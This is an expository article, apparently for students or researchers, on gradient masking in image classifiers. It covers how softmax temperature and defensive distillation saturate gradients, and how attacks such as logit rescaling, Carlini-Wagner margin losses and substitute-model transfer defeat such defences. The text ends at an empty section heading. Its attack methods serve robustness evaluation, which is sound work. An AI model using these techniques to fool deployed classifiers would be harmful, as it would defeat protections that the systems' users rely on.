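# Gradient masking through softmax temperature and non-linear activations, and whether it gives real adversarial robustness

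## Adversarial robustness, gradient-based attacks and gradient masking

An image classifier takes an array of pixel values and returns a class, such as "cat" or "the digit 7". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple numerical operations with weights learned from labelled examples. They can be very accurate on ordinary images and still fail on images that someone has altered slightly to fool them. An adversarial example is an input that the classifier gets wrong because of such a change, where the change is kept within a small fixed limit. Adversarial robustness is resistance to these inputs.

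Most methods for finding adversarial examples rely on the gradient, which gives, for each pixel, how fast the classifier's error grows as that pixel gets brighter. Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients are useless for this search even though adversarial examples still exist. The softmax, which turns class scores into probabilities, can cause it when the scores are very large or when a "temperature" rescales them. The activation function, the nonlinear step between layers, can also cause it when most of its curve is flat or when it jumps. A model with either feature can do well against a gradient-based attack and still be just as easy to fool as before. Some changes of temperature or activation do seem to make classifiers harder to fool, though, and the two cases can look the same in a table of attack results.

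### Budgets, attackers and robust accuracy

The usual formal definition appears in Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. A classifier $g$ computes a score $g_k(x)$ for each of $K$ classes and picks the class with the highest. Take an input $x$ that it correctly assigns to class $c$, a distance $d$ and a number $\epsilon$. Then $z$ is an adversarial example for $x$ if

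$$\arg\max_k g_k(z) \neq c, \qquad d(x,z) \leq \epsilon,$$

and $z$ is a valid input, which for images usually means pixel values between 0 and 1. The number $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget. It means nothing without its distance, and two distances are common. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, so a budget of 8/255 allows the attacker to move every pixel by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels. The $\ell_2$ norm is the ordinary Euclidean length of the whole change.

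Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack anyone has tried on it, so it is an upper bound on the true value. For a fixed model and budget, a published 60% can fall when somebody writes a better attack, but it can never rise. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, point out that one working attack is enough to refute a defence, because the defender has to show that no attack works.

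Attacks also depend on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the architecture, the weights and the details of any defence, and can therefore compute gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker has only partial information, often just the model's answers. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) describes an attack that works with labels alone. The attacker asks the target model for labels, trains a substitute model on them, and computes gradients on the substitute. With 800 queries, a logistic regression substitute and a perturbation budget of 0.3 on handwritten digits, the attack made a model hosted by Amazon misclassify 96.19% of the altered digits and one hosted by Google misclassify 88.94%. These percentages are of all 10,000 altered digits, including any whose originals the models already misclassified. The attack never uses the target's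 own gradient, so masking that gradient would not have helped.

### From the class scores back to the pixels

The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$. The softmax converts them into probabilities, and the cross-entropy loss measures how badly those probabilities fit the true class $y$:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad L = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

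The loss is close to zero when the model is confident and right, and large when it is confident and wrong. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels to raise it.

Differentiating $L$ with respect to a logit gives a very simple result, probability minus label:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = p_i - \mathbf{1}[i = y],$$

where the label $\mathbf{1}[i=y]$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for all others. The chain rule then carries this back to the input. Since the probabilities add up to one, $1 - p_y$ equals the sum of the wrong classes' probabilities, and the input gradient becomes

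$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \nabla_x z_i = \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\, \nabla_x (z_i - z_y).$$

Each term in the right-hand form has a direction, $\nabla_x(z_i - z_y)$, along which the pixels should move to bring the rival class $i$ level with the true class, and a weight, $p_i$, the probability that the model gives to that rival. When the model is very confident in the true class, all the weights are close to zero and so is the whole gradient, however strongly the logits respond to the pixels. The gradient can also vanish before the softmax if an activation inside the network saturates, meaning that it sits on a flat part of its curve, because its near-zero derivative enters $\nabla_x z_i$ as a factor.

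### Attacks that follow the gradient

The simplest attack uses a single gradient. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x^{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, y)).$$

FGSM moves every pixel by the full budget, up or down according to the sign of its gradient entry. This does so much damage because the small changes add up. If a linear score has $n$ weights of average size $m$, moving every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the score by $\epsilon m n$, and an image has thousands of pixels. For logistic regression, FGSM is exact, meaning that no other change within the $\ell_\infty$ budget increases the loss more. One model told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error of 1.6%, and a budget of 0.25 raised the error to 99%.

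Deep networks are only roughly linear, so it pays to recompute the gradient along the way. The basic iterative method (BIM) of Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, repeats the FGSM step with a small step size, one brightness level at a time in their experiments, and after each step clips the image back into the budget. Projected gradient descent (PGD), as Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, use it, makes the same kind of step but starts from a random point inside the budget:

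$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t, y))\right),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ moves the result to the nearest point within the budget. They treat the attack as the inner half of a two-sided problem: the attacker maximises the loss over allowed changes, and adversarial training then minimises that maximum over the weights. From $10^5$ random starts around each of several images, PGD ended at tightly clustered loss values, and Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. Their evidence came from normally trained and adversarially trained networks. On a model with masked gradients, agreement between restarts is poor evidence, because every restart can fail for the same reason.

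FGSM, BIM and PGD in this form are untargeted, meaning that any wrong class counts as a success. A targeted attack picks a class $t$ and lowers the loss for that label instead, so the plus sign becomes a minus and $y$ becomes $t$. Kurakin and colleagues chose as $t$ the class to which the model assigned the lowest probability. On ImageNet, a photograph collection with very many classes, an untargeted attack may only change the prediction from one breed of sled dog to another. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) also covers the one-step version, which targets either the least likely class or a random one.

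### Gradient masking, and what it leaves alone

Athalye and colleagues, borrowing a phrase from earlier work, define masking as the case where a defence "does not have useful gradients" for generating adversarial examples. They sort the defences that mask gradients by design into three kinds:

- Vanishing (or exploding) gradients are too small or too large to use. In their account the typical cause is a very deep computation, such as a defence that feeds a network's output back in as input many times over.
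- Shattered gradients do not exist or are wrong, because the defence contains a non-differentiable step or is numerically unstable.
- Stochastic gradients vary from one run to the next, because the defence randomises the input or the network, and a single sample is a bad estimate of the average.

Masking was common at the time: seven of the nine defences from the 2018 ICLR conference that they examined relied on it.

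A saturated softmax does not fit neatly into this scheme. Its gradient vanishes, but not because the network is deep, and the last stage of the failure is numerical, which would make it a shattered gradient. Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021), in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, describe the vanishing kind more loosely, as gradients too small or too large for an attack's computations. This description covers saturation whatever its cause.

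Masking can also arise unintentionally. Boenisch and colleagues trained digit classifiers with differential privacy, which clips the training gradients and adds noise to them to protect individual records. With strong noise and a loose clipping bound, PGD's success against one architecture stalled after about ten steps and never reached 100% of the inputs that the model had first classified correctly, even at the large budget of 0.3. A second architecture with the same settings did not plateau in this way. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) identifies another cause in label smoothing, which trains a model towards targets that leave a little probability for the wrong classes, and treats the resulting masking as a new category outside the three.

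A masked gradient can also be large. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) studied an ImageNet model trained on one-step attacks. Its average gradient norm was 0.17, compared with 0.10 for an ordinary model. However, the loss surface curved so sharply around each image that the direction of the local gradient was a poor guide to where the loss was high a short distance away. The cosine similarity between the one-step and multi-step perturbations fell from 0.13 to 0.02.

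Robustness depends on how far inputs are from the decision boundary, the surface in input space where the model's answer changes from one class to another. Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, defines a network's robustness as the average length of the smallest perturbation that changes its answer, relative to the length of the input. This definition does not involve gradients. A defence makes the model more robust if it moves the boundary away from the data, but not if it only distorts or removes the gradient that points towards the boundary.

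One network in Gomes's experiments shows the difference clearly. It was trained on FGSM examples with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 16/255, using the small colour photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset. It correctly classified 71% of unaltered test images and 77% of images under an FGSM attack with a budget of 8/255, so the attack raised its accuracy. Under PGD with the same budget, its accuracy was 0%.

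### Multiplying the logits by 100

The softmax version of this effect is easiest to see in a model small enough to work out by hand. Take a linear classifier with two classes and an input for which the correct logit exceeds the wrong one by 5. The wrong class then has probability $1/(1+e^5)$, or about 0.0067. To make the distance concrete, let the gap between the logits be a weighted sum of 784 pixels, as in a 28-by-28 image of a digit, with every weight equal to plus or minus 0.1. Changing every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the worst direction shrinks the gap by $78.4\,\epsilon$, so the boundary lies at an $\ell_\infty$ distance of $5/78.4$, about 0.064. FGSM with a budget of 0.1 takes the gap from 5 to about −2.8, and the classifier gets the image wrong. (Assume that no pixel hits its limits of 0 and 1 on the way.)

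Multiplying both logits by 100 raises the gap between them to 500 and gives the wrong class a probability of about $e^{-500}$, or $10^{-217}$. The smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can hold is about $10^{-45}$, roughly $e^{-103}$, so the computer stores a zero. The stored probability of the right class is then exactly 1, and the loss and every entry of the gradient are exactly 0. FGSM adds $\epsilon$ times the sign of the gradient, which is now zero, so it returns the image unchanged. The boundary has not moved, because the gap is 100 times as large but so is every weight, and $500/7840$ is still 0.064. The perturbation that fooled the first model still fools this one, but FGSM cannot find it.

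PGD's random start doesn't restore the gradient. A random perturbation within the budget of 0.1 mostly cancels out across the 784 pixels and typically changes the enlarged gap by about 16. The attack therefore starts at about 484 or 516 instead of 500, where the gradient has also vanished.

Small gradients do not by themselves protect a model against attacks of the FGSM family. FGSM, BIM and PGD in the $\ell_\infty$ norm use only the sign of the gradient. Multiplying the logits by 3 instead of 100 makes the gap 15 and the gradient about 7,000 times smaller than in the original model. An attack with steps proportional to the gradient would barely change the input. But 32-bit arithmetic still resolves the two terms of this gradient to within a few per cent, so the sign-based attacks take the same full-sized steps as before.

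These attacks do stop working when the gradient is exactly zero, or so small that rounding error decides its signs. The second problem starts at a much smaller logit gap. In 32-bit arithmetic, the probability of the right class rounds to exactly 1 once the gap exceeds about 17, and its term in the gradient, $(p_y - 1)\nabla_x z_y$, disappears. The wrong class's term survives until the gap reaches about 103. In between, the attacker takes full-size steps using only the wrong class's term, whose signs may be wrong for many pixels. Using 64-bit arithmetic only raises the thresholds to about 37 and 744.

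The failure also depends on which loss the attacker chooses. In a targeted attack on the enlarged model, the label is the wrong class, whose probability is near 0, so probability minus label is about −1 for that class and +1 for the other, and the gradient does not vanish. A saturated softmax therefore blocks the untargeted attack but not the targeted one, provided the loss is computed in a numerically stable way. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) includes this among its repairs, switching to another label where the loss for the true label is close to zero. The paper reports many inputs on which FGSM failed and the loss was below $10^{-8}$ because of a large gap between logits, and it does not count these failures as evidence of robustness.

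Real networks behave like the toy model. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) explains that multiplying all logits by a positive constant changes no decision, but shrinks the cross-entropy gradient towards zero for correctly classified inputs as the constant grows. On a real computer the gradient reaches zero at some finite value of the constant, and PGD gets stuck. Croce and Hein tested the reverse on a published CIFAR-10 defence by dividing its logits by 10, 100 and 1,000. Without the division, almost every gradient entry at correctly classified inputs was zero and PGD had almost no effect. With it, the same attack gave a much lower and more accurate estimate of robust accuracy.

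*Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that this defence kept 79.12% accuracy under 100 steps of PGD at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, compared with 81.30% on unaltered images. When the attack first divided the logits by the difference between the top two, accuracy fell to 40.15%. An ensemble of attacks that needs far more computation reduced accuracy to 39.77%, so dividing the logits was enough to produce nearly all of that drop.

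That case is extreme. For the other 14 CIFAR-10 models in the same comparison, the division lowered robust accuracy by half a point to just over three points. Yu and colleagues attribute these smaller drops to floating-point error too, but that is harder to accept because rescaling the logits also changes how the gradient weights the rival classes, which can make an attack better or worse even without rounding. Their results do not separate the two explanations. *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks* (2021) likewise found that standard PGD overstated robust accuracy by more than 7 percentage points, compared with stronger attacks, for only four of its 19 models. Besides very large logits, it reported that some models had logits bunched close to zero, where the loss hardly changes from one step to the next.

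### Rescaling and retraining

Multiplying the logits by 100 does not change the top class, and neither does applying any strictly increasing function $h$ to every logit. If $z_a$ is larger than $z_b$, then $h(z_a)$ is larger than $h(z_b)$, so the top class stays the same for every input. The decision boundary therefore does not move, and the adversarial examples within any given budget are the same inputs as before. Dividing the logits by a temperature is such a function, and so is passing each of them through a sigmoid or a hyperbolic tangent. Any robustness a trained model appears to gain when such a function is added must be masking.

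This result holds only if the same function is applied to every class and the arithmetic is exact. Doubling only the "cat" logit, for example, would move the boundary. The hyperbolic tangents of 12 and 15 are different numbers, but 32-bit arithmetic rounds both to 1, so the prediction depends on how the software breaks ties.

The weights also have to stay the same. Defensive distillation, for instance, trains a network at a high temperature and then uses it at a temperature of 1. This enlarges the logits that reach the softmax, much as in the example above, but it also produces a newly trained network. Probability minus label also scales the weight updates during training, so a different training temperature or activation changes which examples continue to affect the weights and for how long. Goodfellow and colleagues noticed, for example, that in logistic regression the effect of adversarial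 training on the weights can fade once the model is confident enough for its loss to saturate. A network trained with a different temperature or activation is a different function, and its decision boundary may be further from the data than the old one, or closer.

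## Softmax temperature and defensive distillation

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed defensive distillation, which needs no adversarial examples during training. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, describe it as the state of the art of its time and note that an attack defeated it within a year.

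The temperature is a number $T$ that divides every logit before the softmax:

$$p_i(T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

At $T=1$ this is the ordinary softmax. Logits of 6, 2 and 0 give probabilities of 98%, 1.8% and 0.2%. At $T=10$ the same logits give 45%, 30% and 25%, and as $T$ grows further the probabilities approach equality.

### Training twice at the same temperature

Distillation started as a way to compress networks. A small network learned from the output probabilities of a large one, so that it could run on a phone, for example. Papernot and colleagues kept the two networks the same size and changed the purpose. Their procedure has four steps:

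1. Train a network, the teacher, on the ordinary labels with a high training temperature, such as 20 or 100.
2. Run the teacher on every training image at the same temperature and keep its probabilities. These are the soft labels. A badly written 7 might get 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1".
3. Train a second network with the same architecture, the student, on the soft labels, again at the same temperature.
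4. Discard the teacher and run the student at a test temperature of 1.

Papernot and colleagues reasoned that an ordinary label pushes the network towards complete certainty even when the digit is ambiguous, while a soft label also carries information about which classes resemble each other. Training on soft labels should therefore keep the student from overfitting the training images. They concede that the training loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's, so a perfectly trained student would be a copy of the teacher. They rely on imperfect training to make the two differ.

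### Why the student's logits grow

During training, the loss depends on the logits only after they are divided by $T$. If ordinary training would end with logits $z$, a network trained at temperature $T$ gets the same loss from logits $Tz$, which it can produce simply by multiplying its last-layer weights by $T$. Training therefore scales up the logits until they roughly cancel the temperature. This also happens to the teacher, so its soft labels are much less soft than a temperature of 100 suggests.

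Papernot and colleagues seem to have expected the logits to stay the same as the temperature rose. They report that the average highest probability from their CIFAR-10 network was 0.72 at a temperature of 1, 0.14 at 20 and 0.11 at 40, which is close to an even split between the ten classes. These figures fit a network whose temperature is raised after training, with its logits fixed, rather than one trained at the higher temperature.

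Carlini and Wagner (2016) measured this growth in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. They reimplemented the method on the MNIST handwritten digits with $T=100$ and summed the absolute values of the ten logits for each image. The mean sum was 5.8 without distillation and 482 with it, about 83 times as large. The standard deviations were 6.4 and 457, so the sums varied widely between images.

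At test time the division by $T$ disappears and the large logits go straight into the softmax. If $z$ again stands for the logits of an ordinary network and the student's are $Tz$, the untargeted gradient is

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \, T\, \nabla_x (z_i - z_y), \qquad p_i \approx e^{-T(z_y - z_i)}.$$

The factor $T$ makes each term larger, but the exponential shrinks it by far more. Training at a temperature of 100 multiplies an ordinary gap of 5 between the logits by 100. This reproduces the toy model with its logits multiplied by 100, where the computer stores the gradient as zero.

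### The original claims

Papernot and colleagues tested the method with the saliency attack from *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), a targeted attack that makes large changes to a few pixels. It computes how each class output responds to each pixel, ranks the pixels by how much they help the target class, pushes the best ones to an extreme value, and repeats. The attack could change up to 112 input values, each by any amount. They took 100 random test images from each dataset and tried to make the network misclassify each image as each of the nine wrong classes, for a total of 900 attempts per network. The table gives the share of these 900 attempts that succeeded.

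| Training temperature | No distillation | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.89% | 91% | 82.23% | 24.67% | 6.78% | 1.34% | 0.45% | 0.45% |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.89% | 92.78% | 87.67% | 67% | 47.56% | 18.23% | 9.34% | 5.11% |

Accuracy on unaltered images hardly suffered, with a loss of less than 1.28 percentage points on MNIST and at most 1.37 on CIFAR-10.

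In the column for a temperature of 1, the student also learned from a teacher's soft labels, yet the attack succeeded about as often as on an undistilled network. Soft labels alone gave almost no protection, and the success rate fell sharply only as the temperature rose. In another control, Papernot and colleagues replaced the teacher's probabilities with fixed targets of 0.9 for the right class and 0.01 for each wrong one, and the attack still succeeded 86% of the time. They concluded that the protection came from the information about similar classes. But fixed targets also keep the logits small, since a network that matches them has a gap of only $\ln 90$, about 4.5, between the right class's logit and each of the others. Growing logits explain the results of both controls without class similarity.

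Other results in the same paper also point to saturation. In the undistilled network, 8 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images had an average gradient below $10^{-40}$, compared with 7,908 in the network distilled at a training temperature of 100. Papernot and colleagues used 32-bit arithmetic, which can barely represent numbers that small, so the distilled network's gradient was effectively zero for most images. They also averaged the distilled network's confidence over the test set, counting wrong answers as zero. At a training temperature of 20, this average was 81.06% and the network's accuracy was 81.39%, so its average confidence when it was right must have been about 99.6%.

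### From low sensitivity to robustness

Papernot and colleagues read the vanishing gradients as a sign of a smoother model, one in which small changes to the input no longer change the output much. Their argument starts from the derivative of a probability with respect to an input value $x_j$:

$$\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial x_j} = \frac{p_i}{T} \left( \frac{\partial z_i}{\partial x_j} - \sum_l p_l\, \frac{\partial z_l}{\partial x_j} \right).$$

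They argue that, for fixed logits, raising $T$ shrinks each of these derivatives, both through the factor $1/T$ and through the division by $T$ inside the exponentials. Returning the temperature to 1 at test time doesn't change the weights, so the lower sensitivity should remain. They call this last step an intuition that needs further analysis.

The logits aren't fixed, though. If they grow by a factor of $T$, so do the derivatives $\partial z/\partial x_j$, which cancels the $1/T$. The student is about as sensitive at its training temperature as an ordinary network is at a temperature of 1.

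Even with fixed logits, the claim fails for confident predictions. Take two classes with a logit gap of 10. At $T=1$, the probability changes by about 0.000045 per unit of change in the gap. At $T=5$ it changes by 0.021, and at $T=100$ by 0.0025, which is still 55 times as much as at $T=1$. Raising the temperature makes predictions that were already uncertain less sensitive, but it makes saturated predictions more sensitive, which gives an attacker the gradient they need.

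The last step in the argument is from sensitivity to robustness. Papernot and colleagues sensibly define robustness as the average size of the smallest perturbation that changes the network's answer. They report that distillation raised it from 1.55% to 13.79% of the input values on MNIST at a training temperature of 20, and from 0.39% to 2.56% on CIFAR-10 at 50. But they estimated the smallest perturbation with the same saliency attack, so the estimate goes up whenever the attack gets stuck. On MNIST, the attack stops after 112 of 784 pixels, which is 14.3% of the image, so the 13.79% average probably comes mostly from attempts that reached that limit.

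Papernot and colleagues also argued that defensive distillation would not start an arms race, because it was unclear how an attacker could exploit knowledge of it.

### Dividing the logits by the temperature

In July 2016 Carlini and Wagner attacked defensive distillation by dividing the student network's logits by $T$ before computing the gradient. Dividing by $T$ doesn't change which class the network predicts, so any input that fools the softened network also fools the deployed one.

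Carlini and Wagner first had to explain why the published saliency attack had failed, since it follows the derivatives of the logits, which a saturated softmax cannot affect. Part of the explanation was that Papernot and colleagues had used a different version. They told Carlini and Wagner that they had used the softmax outputs instead against distilled networks, so the 0.45% comes from that version. *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) gives the derivative of a softmax probability $p_i$ as $p_i(1-p_i)$ with respect to the class's own logit and $-p_i p_j$ with respect to another's. Both expressions contain $p_i$, so when the target's probability rounds to zero, its derivative is zero for every pixel and the attack has no gradient to follow. A targeted attack on the cross-entropy loss can avoid this because it uses the logarithm of that probability.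 The rounding starts at a logit gap of about 103. An ordinary gap of 5 grows to that size at a training temperature of about 20, which is roughly where the MNIST success rate in the table is lowest.

The version of the attack that uses logits also fails, according to Carlini and Wagner, but for a different reason. For each pair of pixels, the attack computes $\alpha$, the effect on the target's logit, and $\beta$, the effect on the sum of all the other logits. Among pairs with positive $\alpha$ and negative $\beta$, it picks the one with the largest $-\alpha\beta$. This gives every logit equal importance. A rise from −100 to −90 counts as much as a 10-point rise for the leading class, even though a class with a logit of −90 is still very unlikely to be predicted. The attack would therefore reject a pair that raised the target's logit by 10 if it also raised that unlikely class's logit by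 15 and left the rest unchanged. Carlini and Wagner say that distillation magnifies the problem by making all the logits larger.

Larger logits alone can't explain this failure. If distillation only multiplied every logit by 100, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ would each be 100 times as large for every pair of pixels, their signs and ranking would stay the same, and the attack would choose the same pixels as before. For the logit version of the attack to fail only after distillation, the proportions between the logits must also have changed. This change could plausibly occur in the logits of very unlikely classes, because they barely affect the loss and training constrains them only weakly. Carlini and Wagner did not measure whether it does.

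Their repaired attack takes the derivatives of $\hat p = \text{softmax}(z/T)$, changes one pixel at a time instead of two, and picks the pixel with the largest $\alpha - \beta$:

$$p^* = \arg\max_p \left( 2\,\frac{\partial \hat p_t}{\partial x_p} - \sum_j \frac{\partial \hat p_j}{\partial x_p} \right).$$

Probabilities add up to one, so the sum on the right is zero, and the rule picks the pixel that most increases the target's softened probability. The old product rule would rank the pixels in the same order here, since $\beta = -\alpha$. Carlini and Wagner report that the new rule did slightly better, but judging by the algebra, nearly all of the improvement probably came from dividing by $T$.

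On the distilled MNIST network with $T=100$, the repaired attack turned 96.4% of images into the chosen wrong class, changing 36.4 pixels on average under the same 112-pixel limit. It also worked at the other training temperatures from 1 to 100. On an undistilled network, it succeeded on 86% of images and changed 45 pixels on average. Carlini and Wagner note that the gap arose because they had tuned the attack to distilled networks, not because distillation made the network easier to fool. A fairer comparison uses the attack suited to each network and gives success rates of 95.89% without distillation and 96.4% with it.

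### A loss on the difference between logits

Dividing by $T$ repairs an attack against one particular defence. A month later Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, described an attack that doesn't need to know the temperature at all. For a target class $t$, it looks for the smallest change $\delta$ by minimising

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\left( \max_{i \neq t} z_i(x') - z_t(x'),\; -\kappa \right).$$

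The function $f$ measures how far the target class's logit is below the largest other logit. With $\kappa = 0$, $f$ is positive while another class has a higher logit and reaches zero when the target's logit equals the largest other logit. After that, the attack's objective depends only on the size of the change to the input. A larger $\kappa$ makes the attack continue until the target's logit exceeds all others by at least $\kappa$.

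While the target class's logit $z_t$ is below the largest other logit $z_r$, the gradient of $f$ is $\nabla_x(z_r - z_t)$. The cross-entropy gradient contains the same kind of direction but multiplies it by a probability, whereas here the multiplier is always 1. Because $f$ doesn't use the softmax, saturation doesn't affect its gradient. The size of the logits doesn't matter either. Multiplying them all by 100 and dividing the constant $c$ by 100 gives the same minimisation problem, and the attack searches for the best $c$ anyway.

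Saturation also hampers attacks on ordinary networks. Carlini and Wagner compared seven loss functions on undistilled MNIST networks with randomly chosen targets. A loss based on the difference between logits succeeded on 100% of inputs, while the same formula with softmax probabilities succeeded on 44%. Cross-entropy also reached 100%, but with a larger average $\ell_2$ distance, 4.35 instead of 3.47. Its gradient was around $2^{-20}$ near the original image and $2^{-1}$ near the adversarial example. A constant $c$ large enough to start the search was therefore far too large by the end, and the search moved quickly to the target class without keeping the change small.

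Carlini and Wagner also built $\ell_0$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks around the same loss. The $\ell_0$ attack minimises the number of changed pixels. It runs the $\ell_2$ attack repeatedly, freezing a pixel that contributed little after each run, until the $\ell_2$ attack fails. The $\ell_\infty$ attack penalises every pixel change above a threshold and lowers the threshold step by step.

All three attacks found an adversarial example for every one of the first 1,000 test images, on distilled networks ($T=100$) and undistilled ones alike. The attacks had no fixed budget, though, so a success rate of 100% only shows that they never got stuck. The distances are more informative. These are averages for random target classes, with pixel values between 0 and 1:

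| Norm | MNIST, undistilled | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, undistilled | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_0$ (pixels) | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| $\ell_2$ | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation adds almost no value. That is fair for MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 the average $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ distances both increased by about 80%. Either the decision boundary moved somewhat farther from the images, or the attack found less efficient perturbations on the distilled network. The averages are consistent with both explanations. The gain is of little practical use either way, because an $\ell_\infty$ distance of 0.023 is about 6/255, which is still within the common budget of 8/255.

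Carlini and Wagner trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and found a correlation of −0.05 between temperature and the mean $\ell_2$ distance to adversarial examples. If temperature itself made networks robust, this distance should have grown with it. The success rate of the saliency attack fell rapidly over the same range, as it had in the original work on defensive distillation.

They also broke the defence without using its gradients, by making adversarial examples on an ordinary MNIST network and testing them on a distilled one. Raising $\kappa$ produces examples that the first network misclassifies by a wider margin, and these transfer more often. The margin has to be in logits because, as *How the Softmax Output is Misleading* (2018) shows, a probability that has rounded to 1 stays the same when the largest logit increases. Nearly all examples transferred between two ordinary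 networks at a $\kappa$ of about 20, but reaching that rate from an ordinary network to a distilled one took a $\kappa$ of 40. Larger margins also require larger perturbations, so the experiment shows that the distilled network has the same kind of weakness, but not that it is equally weak at a fixed perturbation budget.

The L-BFGS attack, an early method that minimises cross-entropy and the size of the change together, works on distilled networks again if it uses the logit difference or divides the logits by $T$. FGSM still fails after the division, and Carlini and Wagner say they cannot explain why. FGSM is a crude attack in this setting. Its targeted form reached only 42% of random targets on their undistilled MNIST network, so its failure on distilled networks does not mean that there are no adversarial examples nearby.

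### The reply and the revised method

*On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016), a three-page report published the same July, does not mention Carlini and Wagner or test their attack, although it is sometimes taken as a response to it. It reports that FGSM with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.3 succeeded on 88.03% of the MNIST test images without distillation and on fewer than 1.5% with distillation at a training temperature of 100.

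Gradient masking would produce the same result. FGSM leaves an image unchanged when its gradient is zero, and a distilled network misclassifies about 1% of unaltered digits. If the count of FGSM's successes includes those digits, the attack may have fooled the network on almost no others. Carlini and Wagner's $\ell_\infty$ attack shows that the cause is masking rather than robustness. On their distilled MNIST network, it needed an average change of 0.18 for a random target and 0.25 for the hardest of the nine possible targets, both below the budget of 0.3.

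A year later, the defence's inventors, Papernot and McDaniel (2017), acknowledged in *Extending Defensive Distillation* that attackers can evade the original method, either with examples from a substitute model or with optimisation attacks like Carlini and Wagner's. They attribute the second weakness to gradient masking. Their revised method still trains one network on the outputs of another, but keeps both at a temperature of 1 throughout.

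The new soft labels encode the first network's uncertainty about each training image. The first network processes the image 20 times with dropout, which disables a random selection of its units on each pass. The uncertainty $\sigma(x)$ is the variance of the logits over these passes. The second network has an extra "outlier" class. Each training label gives this class a probability of $\alpha\,\sigma(x)/\sigma_{\max}$, with $\alpha = 0.9$, and gives the rest to the correct class. A further term in the training loss is meant to deal with very small perturbations. At test time, the network is counted as resisting an attack if it gives the altered image its original class or classifies it as an outlier.

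On MNIST this lowered accuracy from 98.41% to 97.28%, and the network rejected fewer than 1% of unaltered digits as outliers. Without the defence, a fast gradient attack, the saliency attack and an optimisation attack modelled on Carlini and Wagner's succeeded 90.8%, 92.2% and 96.0% of the time. With it, the network handled a large share of the fast gradient and saliency examples correctly up to an $\ell_2$ distance of 4. The optimisation attack still succeeded when its margin $\kappa$ was between 2 and 2.5. An attacker can choose $\kappa$, so the defence should be judged by its results in that range.

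Papernot and McDaniel checked for gradient masking this time. They made adversarial examples on substitute models, some with the defence and some without, and tested those examples on the defended network. The transferred examples succeeded about as often as the direct attacks. They should have done clearly better if masked gradients had been holding the direct attacks back. This is decent evidence against gradient masking, but it comes from three attacks on one easy dataset, and Papernot and McDaniel call their evaluation preliminary.

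Nobody seems to have published an independent test of the revised method. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) mentions it in one sentence, as a fix for numerical instabilities, and calls defensive distillation itself an example of gradient masking. Wiyatno and colleagues discuss only the original method and list three ways to break it: the repaired saliency attack, the attack on logit differences, and adversarial examples from a substitute model.

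*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) still repeats the original numbers for defensive distillation. It describes the method as cutting attack success from 95% to under 0.5%, and credits this to gradients that are smaller by a factor of $10^{30}$. The gradients do shrink by that much, but the factor measures how far the softmax has saturated.

*Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (2025) trained a text classifier with its standard objective at several temperatures and reports that higher ones generally made it more robust to attack. The paper uses a training temperature of 10 for its own method. If such a model runs at a test temperature of 1, its logits will be larger, as a distilled student's are, and an attack that relies on changes in its probabilities will get less information from them. Repeating the attacks with the logits divided by 10 would show how much of the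 improvement remains.

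## Saturating activations inside the network

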